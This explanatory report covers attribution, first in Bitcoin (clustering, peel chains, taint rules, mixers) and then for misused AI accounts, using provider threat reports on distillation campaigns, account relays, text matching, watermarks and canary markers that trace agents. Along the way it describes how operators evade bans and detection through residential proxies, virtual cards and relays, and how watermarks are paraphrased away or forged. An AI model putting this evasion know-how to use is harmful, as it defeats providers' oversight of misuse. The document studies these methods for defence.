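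According to Bitcoin Magazine, *How to Peel a Million*, a 2022 follow-up by George Kappos, Sarah Meiklejohn and others, checked this approach against clusters supplied by a tracing company. It found that using software fingerprints was much more accurate than using co-spend and simpler change rules alone. The comparison doesn't rule out mistakes in the company's own clusters.

### Why clusters collapse

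Even a very accurate rule for identifying change can ruin a clustering of the whole ledger. Möser and Narayanan accepted a guess only when their model gave it a probability of at least 99%. At that threshold, the model misclassified a payment as change about 4 times in 10,000. When they merged clusters using the accepted guesses, one cluster grew to 223.9 million addresses and included 113 of the 273 services they could identify.

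Mistaking a payment for change merges the payer's cluster with the recipient's. Suppose the customers of two exchanges make 10,000 payments from one to the other, and the software mistakes each for change with probability 0.00044. It will make 4.4 mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one, which is enough to merge the two exchanges, is about 99%. Real errors aren't independent, since one odd wallet can cause the same mistake many times, but the busiest services still have the most chances to merge, and they also have the largest clusters.

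Möser and Narayanan solved most of the problem by using the payments as evidence too. If the model gave at least a 99% probability that an output was a payment from one cluster to another, the software could never merge those two clusters. This blocked 413,608 merges and left only seven cases in which two identified services had been joined. The researchers accepted that some of the blocked merges may have been correct. But when they loosened the threshold until the model mistook 1% of payments for change, the number of cases in which services were wrongly joined rose to 60.

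Rules can also become unreliable as wallets change. Meiklejohn and colleagues warned that their 2013 change rule might need replacing if people started using Bitcoin differently. When Möser and Narayanan applied it to the 2021 ledger without manual corrections, it produced a cluster of 298.4 million addresses.

The choice of clustering rules affects findings that seem unrelated to clustering. Möser and Narayanan estimated how much bitcoin had flowed from 15 darknet markets to exchanges. Using co-spend alone, they got a total of 823,839 bitcoins. With the same transactions and tags, adding their change rule raised the total to 937,330, almost 14% more.

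### Peel chains

People with a lot of bitcoin at one address often spend it in a pattern called a peel chain. For example, someone with 100 bitcoins pays out 1 and sends the other 99 to a new change address. From there, they pay out another 1 and send 98 to the next address, and so on, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of steps. Thieves use peel chains to sell stolen coins in small amounts, but exchanges and mining pools also pay their customers this way, so the pattern alone is not a sign of crime.

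An investigator follows a peel chain by identifying the change at each step. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this with 3,171 bitcoins that a thief took from Betcoin, a gambling site, in April 2012. The coins did not move until March 2013, when the price was soaring, and then began to move down a peel chain. After ten steps, a payment went to the exchange Bitcoin-24, and after ten more, another went to Mt. Gox. In all, 374 bitcoins reached exchanges, whose records might have identified the thief.

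An investigator who picks the wrong output at any step starts following an innocent recipient's money. If the investigator picks the right output 99 times in 100, the chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is about 82%, and the chance for 100 steps is about 37%.

Investigators can sometimes check a peel chain at its end. In the Bitcoin Fog case, Bisbee explained that Chainalysis looks for a co-spend between an address at the end of the chain and one from the beginning. A co-spend shows that the same wallet controls both ends, which makes it unlikely that the money passed through strangers in between. Many chains can't be checked this way because the owner spends the last of the coins without combining them with coins from the beginning of the chain.

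### Rules for one service

Clustering firms also write rules for individual services. A darknet market or mixer handles thousands of payments a day with automated scripts, so its transactions tend to look alike. Investigators make test payments to the service and note which address formats it uses, how it handles change, what fees it pays and how it sets the locktime. A program then searches the ledger for addresses that behave the same way. The Bitcoin Fog ruling describes a darknet market that paid higher fees for larger transactions on a sliding scale. Chainalysis used that scale, along with many other markers, to group the market's addresses into one cluster.

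These rules also specify when to keep an address out of the cluster. Chainalysis keeps the details confidential because a service that knew them could edit its scripts to evade them. Judge Randolph Moss accepted that argument in a 2023 decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*. He described a game of cat and mouse in which users responded to co-spend clustering with CoinJoin, and the firms responded with CoinJoin detection.

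Chainalysis (2023) told the court that the defence would receive a list showing which rule it had applied to each address, so that an expert could check the results against the ledger. This check can confirm that an address fits the pattern, but not that the pattern is unique to one service, since two markets running the same software might look identical. Confirming that the pattern is unique requires the service's own records. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis' clusters with the records of three services that police had seized, and found few wrong addresses but, for at least one service, a great many missing ones.

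Chainalysis also uses what it calls an intelligence-based heuristic. According to the ruling, this isn't really a heuristic, because it consists of information from data leaks, court documents and exchanges that share their addresses. Under the same label, the company merges two clusters by hand when it learns that a service has changed wallets. The ledger may show no connection between the two clusters, in which case an outsider can't check the merge.

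### Ethereum and deposit addresses

Co-spend and change rules don't work on Ethereum because each address has a running balance, like a bank account. A simple payment comes from one address and takes exactly the right amount, so there are no inputs to combine and no change to return. People also tend to keep using the same address, which makes them easier to follow but doesn't directly reveal the other addresses they control.

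Exchange deposit addresses provide the most useful link between addresses with the same owner. An exchange creates a deposit address for each customer who wants to deposit money, and later forwards whatever arrives there to its own main address. If two Ethereum addresses send money to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer.

Exchanges don't publish lists of deposit addresses, so software has to find them. *Tutela* (2022), an open-source tool that shows people how exposed their Ethereum addresses are, looks for an address that receives a payment and then sends almost the same amount to a known exchange. It limits both the difference between the amounts and the time between the payments. An address that receives 5 ether and sends 4.999 to an exchange ten minutes later is probably a deposit address, with the missing 0.001 spent on the transaction fee. Looser limits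 find more deposit addresses but also mislabel the addresses of ordinary people who happened to pass money on to an exchange.

The rule can fail even when the software has found a real deposit address. For example, a shopkeeper might ask customers to pay directly into the shop's account at an exchange. The customers would all send money to one deposit address, so the rule would group them as one person, a smaller version of the Mt. Gox collapse.

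Timing and address reuse also help group the addresses of people who use Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a program on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Users deposit a fixed amount and later withdraw it, ideally to a new address. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) covers the mixer's use on three blockchains until August 2024. The simplest of the paper's three rules identifies addresses that made both a deposit and a withdrawal, so it misses users who withdrew only to new addresses.

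An ordinary user's private key produces the same address on Ethereum, Polygon and Binance's blockchain, so an investigator who finds that address on all three knows without guessing that the same key controls it on each.

### Signatures and habits

When a Bitcoin payment has several inputs, cryptography proves only that the holders of all the keys approved it. Treating those holders as one person is a good assumption about behaviour, but it fails for CoinJoin transactions, in which several people combine their payments and each signs for their own inputs. Change rules, service fingerprints and deposit-address rules rely entirely on how people and services usually behave.

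Some habits are also harder to give up than others. The operator of a darknet market can change its fees by editing a script. Avoiding co-spending means keeping every coin separate forever, which becomes impractical when a purchase costs more than any one coin is worth. Joining a CoinJoin takes less discipline, but anyone can see that the coins have been mixed.

The signatures also let a firm test its guesses about habits against evidence in the same public ledger, though that evidence isn't perfect. Möser and Narayanan used co-spends to find out which of their change rules worked, and Chainalysis uses them to confirm peel chains.

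AI providers have no equivalent of the joint signatures that connect blockchain addresses. Each request to an AI model carries one API key, and a customer never needs the keys to two accounts at once. A provider has to infer that accounts share an owner from habits, such as paying with the same card or working the same hours, and it needs some other way to find out how often those inferences are wrong.

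## Grouping AI accounts by operator

Many people who misuse AI models keep spare accounts in case the provider bans them. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes one person in Gaibandha, Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake political news, so banning one account would have left the operator with 28.

AI providers try to find all of an operator's accounts. They have no joint signatures to link accounts, so they combine evidence from payments, network addresses, timing, repeated prompts and text that later appears elsewhere online.

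### What a group of accounts is

Anthropic gives each case a number beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The operator in Gaibandha is GTG-54006. Other numbers cover several people or organisations. GTG-34007 consists of 16 accounts run by two Iranian surveillance units, which worked separately but sent data to the same central database.

GTG-84006 is a looser group. Its accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but at least four of the people behind them worked for media outlets of the same exiled Iranian opposition movement. They also used the same AI agent platform and the same methods. Anthropic thought someone was probably directing them centrally but could not verify the extent of that direction.

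A Bitcoin cluster is supposed to have one controller, but a cluster of AI accounts often shows only that the accounts serve one operation. The people using them may have different employers, and Anthropic notes that some who produced content from shared instruction files never needed to know one another. A cluster can also include accounts that were not misused. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were designing an attack drone swarm, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work.

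### Payments, addresses and metadata

Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner, although relatives or coworkers may also share a card. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that accounts copying Claude's abilities for the Chinese company DeepSeek were working together. Operators can hide this connection with virtual cards, which give one payer many card numbers, or with stolen cards, whose payment records lead to the victims.

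IP addresses are less reliable. Everyone in an office may share one, and so may thousands of customers of a VPN, a service that sends its users' traffic through its own servers. Anthropic grouped three cases as GTG-14021, involving a Chinese police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau, and found the same commercial VPN server in two of them. The shared server is a reason to look further, but on its own it would be poor evidence that one operator ran the accounts.

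The lack of a shared IP address is also weak evidence that accounts have different operators. Residential proxies send traffic through ordinary home connections, so one operator's accounts can appear to belong to unrelated households.

Requests also carry metadata, which can include the customer's software version, language and time zone. Some software also sends a device or installation identifier. Anthropic relied on metadata in all three distillation cases it published in February, but it did not list the details it compared, perhaps for the same reason that Chainalysis keeps its rules for individual services confidential.

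### Timing and repeated prompts

An operator with many accounts often runs them from one program, which leaves a pattern in the timing of their requests. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, where a program spreads requests across accounts so that none handles too many.

Timing can also mislead. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by another Chinese company, MiniMax, the accounts involved moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. But many unrelated customers also switch quickly to new models, as Chainalysis suspected when payments to relays rose after releases. A simultaneous switch is better evidence of a shared operator when the accounts already resemble each other in other ways.

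Prompts can be much more distinctive. The operator in Gaibandha used a script named "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts every time. A Kenyan marketer requested political posts in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. The template connected the political work to commercial work that otherwise had nothing in common with it.

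Even ordinary-looking prompts can help link accounts to one operator. Anthropic gives the example of a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any customer might write that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest one source.

People also copy prompts from each other. PentAGI is a free framework that directs AI agents through a break-in, and everyone who downloads it gets much of the same scaffolding. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking extortionist and a French-speaking political hacker had both used public frameworks of this kind, but found no connection between the two people. Software that grouped accounts by their standing instructions could have mistaken them for one operator.

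### How much a match is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a shared feature points to a shared operator. It is the probability of seeing the shared feature if two accounts have the same operator, divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't.

Suppose a provider has banned one account and knows that its operator has exactly one other, among 10,000 candidates. (The numbers are invented.) Two accounts with the same operator share a network address 80% of the time, and two unrelated accounts do so 1% of the time. A shared address therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.01, or 80.

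About 100 of the 9,999 unrelated accounts will share the address by chance, and the right account has only an 80% chance of being among the matches. If the provider picks one matching account at random, the probability that it is the right one is therefore about 0.8 / (0.8 + 100), which is under 1%.

Now suppose the banned account used a distinctive prompt. An account with the same operator would reuse it half the time, and an unrelated account would have it one time in 10,000, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.0001, or 5,000. If the two signals are independent, the provider can multiply the ratios:

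starting odds × address ratio × prompt ratio = (1 / 9,999) × 80 × 5,000 ≈ 40

Odds of 40 to 1 are a probability of about 98%.

Independence here means that an unrelated account that shares the address is no more likely than any other unrelated account to share the prompt. A relay can easily break this assumption. If the 100 unrelated accounts share an address because they all belong to one relay, and the relay's software adds the same instructions to every request, all 100 will also share the prompt. The shared prompt then adds no evidence, and the probability stays under 1%.

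Partial dependence also greatly reduces the probability that a match is right. If just two of the 100 accounts had downloaded the same prompt template, the expected number of wrong matches would be 2, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 right ones, and the probability would fall from 98% to about 17%.

The risk grows when a provider compares every account with every other, because 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs. At a 1% rate of chance matches, half a million unrelated pairs would share an address. Merging accounts that share an address could put most of them in one cluster, much as co-spend did with Mt. Gox's customers. Requiring the prompt to match as well would leave about 50 false pairs, but again only if the signals were independent.

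Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives ratios like these in its threat reports. They use phrases such as "high confidence", so a reader can't tell how much each signal contributed or whether the company checked that its signals were independent.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, takes so many requests that companies doing it secretly have to spread them over many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at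 over 151 million exchanges.

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 800 per account. Each request included the same inserted instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. The repeated instruction is good evidence that the requests from these accounts came from one system.

The accounts were harder to assign. Anthropic first banned a pool of nearly 5,000, which had used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. The operators quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi because one relay service was supplying several companies. Assigning each account to a single customer would have attributed its competitors' requests to Alibaba. When companies share accounts, a provider has to group individual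 requests rather than whole accounts.

Anthropic investigated an account that had written an application for funding to study orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The account logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. This helped link the account to a relay but could not identify the applicant, who was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers using the relay.

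Some relayed traffic doesn't look repetitive. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through a network of 5,380 accounts. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day on average. Moonshot's customers had written the requests for their own purposes, so the wording would not have tied the accounts together either. Anthropic says it looks for irregular metadata to find relay accounts, which may be how it caught these.

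Outsiders can't check the 151 million figure because Anthropic has not published the accounts or the rule it used to assign requests to Alibaba. The increase since June could come from heavier use, accounts that Anthropic connected to the campaign later, or both. The two figures also cover different periods. The grouping rule can also change such totals, as it did with estimates of darknet market payments.

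Anthropic also has a commercial interest in accusing a competitor. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) cite Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He called the June allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Both points could be true even if the accounts were grouped correctly. Publishing the grouping rule, or letting an independent expert examine it, would do more to settle whether they were.

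### Text that turns up elsewhere

The best evidence for linking accounts sometimes comes from outside the provider's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, connected to a Russian propaganda network called Rybar, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Strangers would not have written six tweets that matched the output of one prompt, so the accounts almost certainly had a common source.

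The six X accounts may still have had different owners. OpenAI could not establish how the text its models had written reached the accounts, which also posted material from other sources. Rybar's representative might have controlled all six accounts, or sent the text to six people who agreed to post it.

Published text can also connect ChatGPT accounts that otherwise have little in common. OpenAI banned users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere who were promoting Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English, while the others mostly used Russian. But their work appeared on the same set of Facebook pages, and Facebook listed managers in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay for some of those pages.

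This is about as close as AI investigations come to co-spend. Only someone with access to a Facebook page can publish under its name, so whoever ran the pages must have been receiving the group's text. But page access is easier to share than a signature, and a page's managers can buy articles from several freelancers. The user in Pakistan was connected to a business that did such work for hire. The evidence therefore supports treating the accounts as part of one operation, but not attributing them all to a single operator.

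Website hosting can provide a similar link. Anthropic investigated about 70 supposedly independent news sites and found that they all ran from one installation on a hosting service. An identifier on the installation tied them to one operator's account. Publishing through it would normally require the operator's login, so this is much stronger evidence than a shared VPN server.

### An overlap that OpenAI thought too weak

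OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of both wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and produced short comments and images for fake accounts on X. OpenAI still treated the clusters as separate operations, which suggests it considered those similarities weak evidence of a shared operator.

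One cluster, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Its operators seemed to be a social media team at a private company. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade policy and used terms common in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify the institution behind it.

OpenAI then looked for links between "Tech and Tariffs" and other activity on X. A set of fake X accounts had been falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of them seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not use its logs to connect them to the cluster. But they repeatedly interacted on X with accounts that had posted the cluster's work. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours, and every account that quoted it appeared to be fake. OpenAI concluded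 that the two sets were probably one network.

That seems reasonable, because two unrelated groups are unlikely to converge on a post that only fake accounts quoted. But OpenAI was judging accounts that had attacked its reputation, so independent confirmation would be welcome. X has apparently since suspended the accounts, which makes them harder for others to examine.

The third overlap was weaker. One X account that had posted a "Tech and Tariffs" cartoon had also shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., that had been posted by accounts from an earlier Chinese operation OpenAI called "Nine-emdash Line". OpenAI considered the match "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" and did not merge the two operations.

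Anyone can copy an image from X, and separate teams promoting the same government's views may well choose the same images. A match is therefore fairly likely even if the operators are different, which keeps the likelihood ratio low. Merging the two operations would also have linked every account in the earlier one to the new one based on a few images.

### When skill is no longer a clue

Investigators have long grouped break-ins partly by the attackers' techniques and skill. A campaign that used custom-made tools against many victims suggested a well-funded team, probably working for a state. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Its cases include a lone political hacker, a loose group of thieves and suspected Russian spies, all of whom used AI agents to run campaigns that once needed teams of specialists.

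AI-written code makes grouping by style less reliable. Unrelated attackers look more alike when the same model writes their tools, so an investigator may merge them. One attacker can also look like several. The suspected Russian spies had AI agents rewrite their malware whenever a security product detected it, so an investigator comparing code from different months might not realise it came from the same attackers.

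*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers classified 13,873 observed actions using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the threat the user posed, how much the model helped and the actual or potential damage.

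Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques an account used (0.27). The highest-scoring attacker, who had Claude run much of an espionage campaign on its own, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. That attacker stood out because of the software that let Claude chain the techniques together.

The study measured risk and did not try to link accounts, but by its counts, a shared technique would be weak evidence that two accounts have the same operator. Claude helped 574 of the 832 accounts, or 69%, to develop malware and other attack tools, so an unrelated account from the sample would have a 69% chance of matching a suspect account that did this. The likelihood ratio for that match can't exceed 1 / 0.69, or about 1.4. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a hacked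 network, was less common, but it still appeared in 54 accounts, so its ratio is at most about 15.

Several rare techniques together would be stronger evidence, but they are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who has broken into a network tends to need many of them at once. Rare techniques may also become common. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase.

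The sample also has limits. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they counted each account as a separate attacker. If one person ran ten accounts, that person's habits counted ten times.

Anthropic still groups some attackers by method. It attributed several clusters of accounts to suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters because their approaches and aims were similar, although they used their own tools and workflows. Such similarities are weaker evidence than a shared script or deployment, because many hackers steal passwords, copy databases and demand money.

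An operator's instructions to a model may identify the operator better than the code the model writes. Anthropic expects the person in Gaibandha to open new accounts and has built detection around the habits it recorded. Those habits may well include the fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts, though the operator could change these numbers in the script in a few seconds.

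## Following an incident back to an account

Investigations usually start with harm, such as a ransom payment, a phishing email or a rogue AI agent. A company that pays a ransom in bitcoin has the criminal's address, and investigators can trace the money from there. A company that receives a phishing email written with AI has only the email, and nothing in its text identifies the AI account used to write it.

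### Following money by hops

Investigators follow coins along the ledger from one address to the next, and call each intermediate wallet a hop. TRM Labs' *Indirect risk* gives the example of a customer who pays Wallet A, which pays Wallet B, which pays a sanctioned exchange. The customer has indirect exposure to the exchange. Exposure is direct when there is no wallet in between.

The industry has not agreed on how many hops make a link too remote to matter. A fixed limit would be easy to evade because addresses are free. If banks ignored anything more than five hops away, thieves would move their coins six times. Crowdfund Insider quotes Chainalysis as saying that Reactor counts indirect exposure through any number of intermediate addresses, as long as none belongs to a service. But without a limit, a great many people have some distant connection to a crime, so tracing tools also have to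 work out how much of the money is tainted.

### Dividing mixed money

Suppose an address receives 3 stolen coins, then 7 clean ones, and pays out 4, then 6. The ledger doesn't show which coins in each payment were stolen, and there are three common rules for deciding.

| Rule | Stolen coins in the payment of 4 | Stolen coins in the payment of 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 4 | 6 | 10 |
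| Haircut | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| First-in-first-out | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Under the poison rule, everything that leaves the address counts as stolen. Under haircut, each payment counts as 30% stolen, because 3 of the 10 coins were. Under first-in-first-out, coins count as leaving in the order they arrived, so the payment of 4 contains all 3 stolen coins and 1 clean one. An exchange that receives the payment of 6 would see an exposure of 100%, 30% or nothing, depending on the rule its software uses.

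The poison rule counts 3 stolen coins as 10, and the total keeps growing as the money moves. The haircut rule keeps the total right but spreads it thinly. If someone mixes one stolen coin with one clean coin and pays the two to different people, and each recipient does the same, then after ten rounds 1,024 people hold a coin that is about 0.1% stolen. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) reports a test of both rules on two major thefts from 2014, in which more than 90% of the wallets active on the network were tainted by 2017. Refunding the victims from the tainted coins would have taken money from nearly everyone who used Bitcoin.

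First-in-first-out keeps the stolen coins together. It comes from Clayton's case, an 1816 English dispute over a failed bank, in which the judge matched the earliest withdrawals from an account with the earliest deposits. *Making Bitcoin Legal* applies the rule to Bitcoin. In *Bitcoin Redux*, Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) combine it with *nemo dat*, the principle that nobody can pass on ownership they don't have, and argue that the two make the proceeds of crime much simpler to trace.

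The rule is still a convention and doesn't establish where the stolen coins went. If the 7 clean coins had arrived first, the payment of 4 would be clean and the payment of 6 would contain all 3 stolen coins. The payer's software also chooses the order of the inputs and outputs in a Bitcoin transaction. A thief who knew investigators used this rule could arrange them so that the rule assigned the stolen coins to a stranger.

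An exposure figure also depends on which sources the tool flags. *Tracing firms say Binance’s clean up claims left out key crime stats*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a Binance report on its record with illicit funds. Chainalysis objected that the data seemed to leave out some categories of crime, including money stolen in hacks.

### What mixers do to a trail

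The poison, haircut and first-in-first-out rules can't identify a thief's new address in the following case. Suppose ten people, one of them a thief, each deposit 1 bitcoin in a mixer and later withdraw 1 bitcoin to a new address. Poison marks all ten withdrawals as stolen, and haircut marks each as 10% stolen. First-in-first-out matches withdrawals to deposits in order, so it assigns the stolen coin to whoever withdrew in the same position as the thief's deposit, and that person is probably innocent.

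A mixer's operator may be able to trace a transaction to the user behind it. *Mixed Signals* (Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues, 2023) analyzes internal data from the mixer BestMixer. The data covers 15,574 transactions by 8,838 users between July 2018 and June 2019, worth about $45 million. Users hid their IP address behind a VPN or a rented server in 61% of the transactions. For the other 39%, or about 6,000 transactions, anyone who obtained the data would have an IP address that might lead to the user.

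Tornado Cash, which the United States sanctioned from 2022 to 2025, has no operator with such records because it is only a program. It has a separate pool for each deposit size, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, so the size of a withdrawal doesn't reveal which deposit it came from. To withdraw, the user supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The deposits that could have funded a withdrawal are called its anonymity set.

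Investigators can link mixer deposits to withdrawals when users are careless. *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020) looked for people who used one address for both, chose the same unusual transaction fee for both, or sent money directly between their deposit and withdrawal addresses. By April 4, 2020, these rules had linked 395 withdrawals, including 218 from the 0.1 ether pool and 7 from the 100 ether pool. Most of the linked users of the 0.1 ether pool withdrew within a day of depositing. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) describes another mistake, in which users withdraw to a new address but pay the transaction fee from the old one.

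One user's carelessness also weakens everyone else's privacy. If a pool has 100 deposits and investigators match 30 of them to withdrawals, each remaining withdrawal has 70 possible sources instead of 100.

*Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* gives the most recent estimates. Two rules, based on address reuse and direct transfers, linked 5.1% to 12.6% of withdrawals to a deposit, depending on the blockchain. A third rule, which matches deposits to withdrawals by their order in time, added 15 to 22 percentage points. Together the rules linked more than $2.3 billion in withdrawals but left most withdrawals unlinked.

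The method relies mostly on the timing rule, which is also its least certain part. Statistical tests showed that the rule's matches were very unlikely to be pure chance, so it detects something real, but individual matches may still be wrong. One of the paper's authors withdrew it in November 2025 because of mistakes in its references, so the figures are provisional.

### The dispute over Hamas' cryptocurrency

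On October 10, 2023, three days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Wall Street Journal reported that militant groups in Gaza had raised millions in cryptocurrency. *U.S. lawmakers are taking aim at digital assets' role* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023) gives the sources of the two main figures. Elliptic's data showed that wallets Israel had linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a separate group from Hamas, had received as much as $93 million between August 2021 and June 2023. BitOK, an analytics company in Tel Aviv, supplied the $41 million figure for wallets linked to Hamas.

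A week later, 105 members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the White House and the Treasury demanding action. Their letter apparently gave the two figures as a single total. Roberts (2023), in the opinion column *The Wall Street Journal and Liz Warren double down*, quotes it as putting the amount that went to Hamas at "over $130 million", about the sum of the two.

Both figures counted everything the wallets had received. Some militants moved their money through brokers who also had other customers, so the totals could include those customers' money. Levin (2023), in *Crypto Crime in Context*, told Congress that analysts have to separate the funds a group holds itself from those of the businesses that move its money, and then work out what portion of each business's funds relates to terrorism.

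The Defiant's *No, Hamas Isn’t Raising Millions Through Crypto* quotes a Chainalysis example in which an address had received about $82 million, including about $450,000 from a wallet known to be connected to terrorism. Chainalysis concluded from the address's activity that it probably belonged to a service provider. Counting the whole $82 million as terrorist money would overstate the known amount by a factor of about 180. This would be even cruder than the poison method, because it would include money that arrived before the first suspicious payment.

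Elliptic responded on October 25 that there was no evidence that Hamas had received significant donations in cryptocurrency, and that some of the wallets behind the $93 million probably belonged to small brokers. It added that the most prominent public campaign since the attack, by the pro-Hamas news organisation Gaza Now, had raised only $21,000. That figure covers a few weeks of donations to one campaign, so it doesn't show how much the groups had received in previous years.

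Elliptic shared some of the blame for the confusion with the Journal's reporters. According to CoinDesk's *Media Reported Hamas Got Millions Via Crypto* (2023), one of the reporters, Ian Talley, pointed to a July post in which Elliptic described seized "crypto wallets worth $94 million linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad". A reader could easily think this meant the group had the money.

Tracing firms have a commercial interest in playing down crime on the blockchain, since many of their customers are cryptocurrency businesses. But the US government largely agreed with them. At a February 2024 hearing, Treasury official Brian Nelson said that the Journal's figures covered whole wallets and didn't separate out what had gone to the two groups (Office of Congressman Tom Emmer, *Emmer Presses Treasury Undersecretary Nelson on Erroneous Reports of Crypto Terror Financing*, 2024). He didn't expect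 the true amount to be very high, but would discuss precise numbers only in a classified setting.

The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Financing* (2024) still called the scale of the fundraising unclear that December. It also cited a later Journal report that the Treasury was investigating $165 million in transactions that might have helped finance Hamas. That figure is also an amount under suspicion, not an amount received. The original totals were almost certainly much too high, but the public still has no reliable replacement. Nobody can calculate one from the ledger alone, because only the brokers know which customer made which deposit.

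### Searching AI logs for matching text

AI-generated text has no equivalent of the ransom address, but a provider can search its own logs for the text. OpenAI did this when it found six of one user's seven generated tweets on X. A provider can, for example, cut the suspicious text into overlapping runs of eight words, hash each run, and look up the hashes in an index of the model's logged answers. If several sentences exactly match a logged answer, that is very strong evidence that the text came from that conversation.

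Changing one word in every eight can defeat this search because it breaks every run. The provider can instead compare texts by meaning, but then it will also find other people's answers on the same subject. In an invented example, a provider has 3 billion answers from the past 30 days and its software wrongly matches one unrelated answer in a million, so the search returns about 3,000 wrong matches. If investigators knew the ten-minute period in which the text was generated, the provider would search only about 700,000 answers and expect 0.7 wrong matches.

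Investigators rarely know precisely when a text was generated. A fraudster can generate an email weeks before sending it, and the provider may have deleted the conversation by then. The victim also doesn't know which provider to ask, and there is none if the fraudster ran the model privately. Even a correct match shows only which account generated the text, not who was using the account or who sent the email.

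### Watermarks

A provider could also watermark text as its model writes it. Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of one. In a common type of watermark, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Someone with the key can count the green tokens. If the lists are equal in size, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked.

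Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) reviewed these methods in *SoK*, mainly as a defence against distillation. They found that watermarks made a model's output more distinctive but could noticeably reduce its quality, and concluded that the technique was not ready for real-world use. An attacker can often remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text. With some watermarks, an attacker who collects enough marked text can also forge the mark and make a provider look responsible for text its model never wrote. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but decided not to use it, partly because users indicated they might use the service less.

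Ordinary watermarks can't attribute a text to a customer because they identify only the model. A provider could give each account its own key, but it would then have to test a suspicious text against every key. With 10 million accounts, a test with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce about 300 false matches. Lowering the rate to about one in a billion would fix this for long texts, but a 60-token tweet would then need about 54 green tokens, which leaves the model very little choice of words. Separate keys would also make forgery more dangerous, since a forger could frame a particular customer.

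### Marking what an agent reads

Investigators have another opportunity when an incident involves an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to act on its own, because the agent has to keep reading new material. A scam agent reads its victims' replies, and a hacking agent reads the responses of the server it is attacking. If the agent runs on a provider's model, this material usually passes through the provider's computers.

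Researchers proposed a protocol in 2026 for tracing an agent to the account behind it. An authorised investigator plants a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and records when the agent reads it. The investigator then asks AI providers to search their logs from around that time. Each provider searches privately and produces a ranked list of matching sessions, which it can act on itself or pass to the investigator. The investigator doesn't see anyone else's conversations. The method resembles the test purchases that Meiklejohn and colleagues made to tag Bitcoin services, since in both the investigator creates a new link by interacting with the target.

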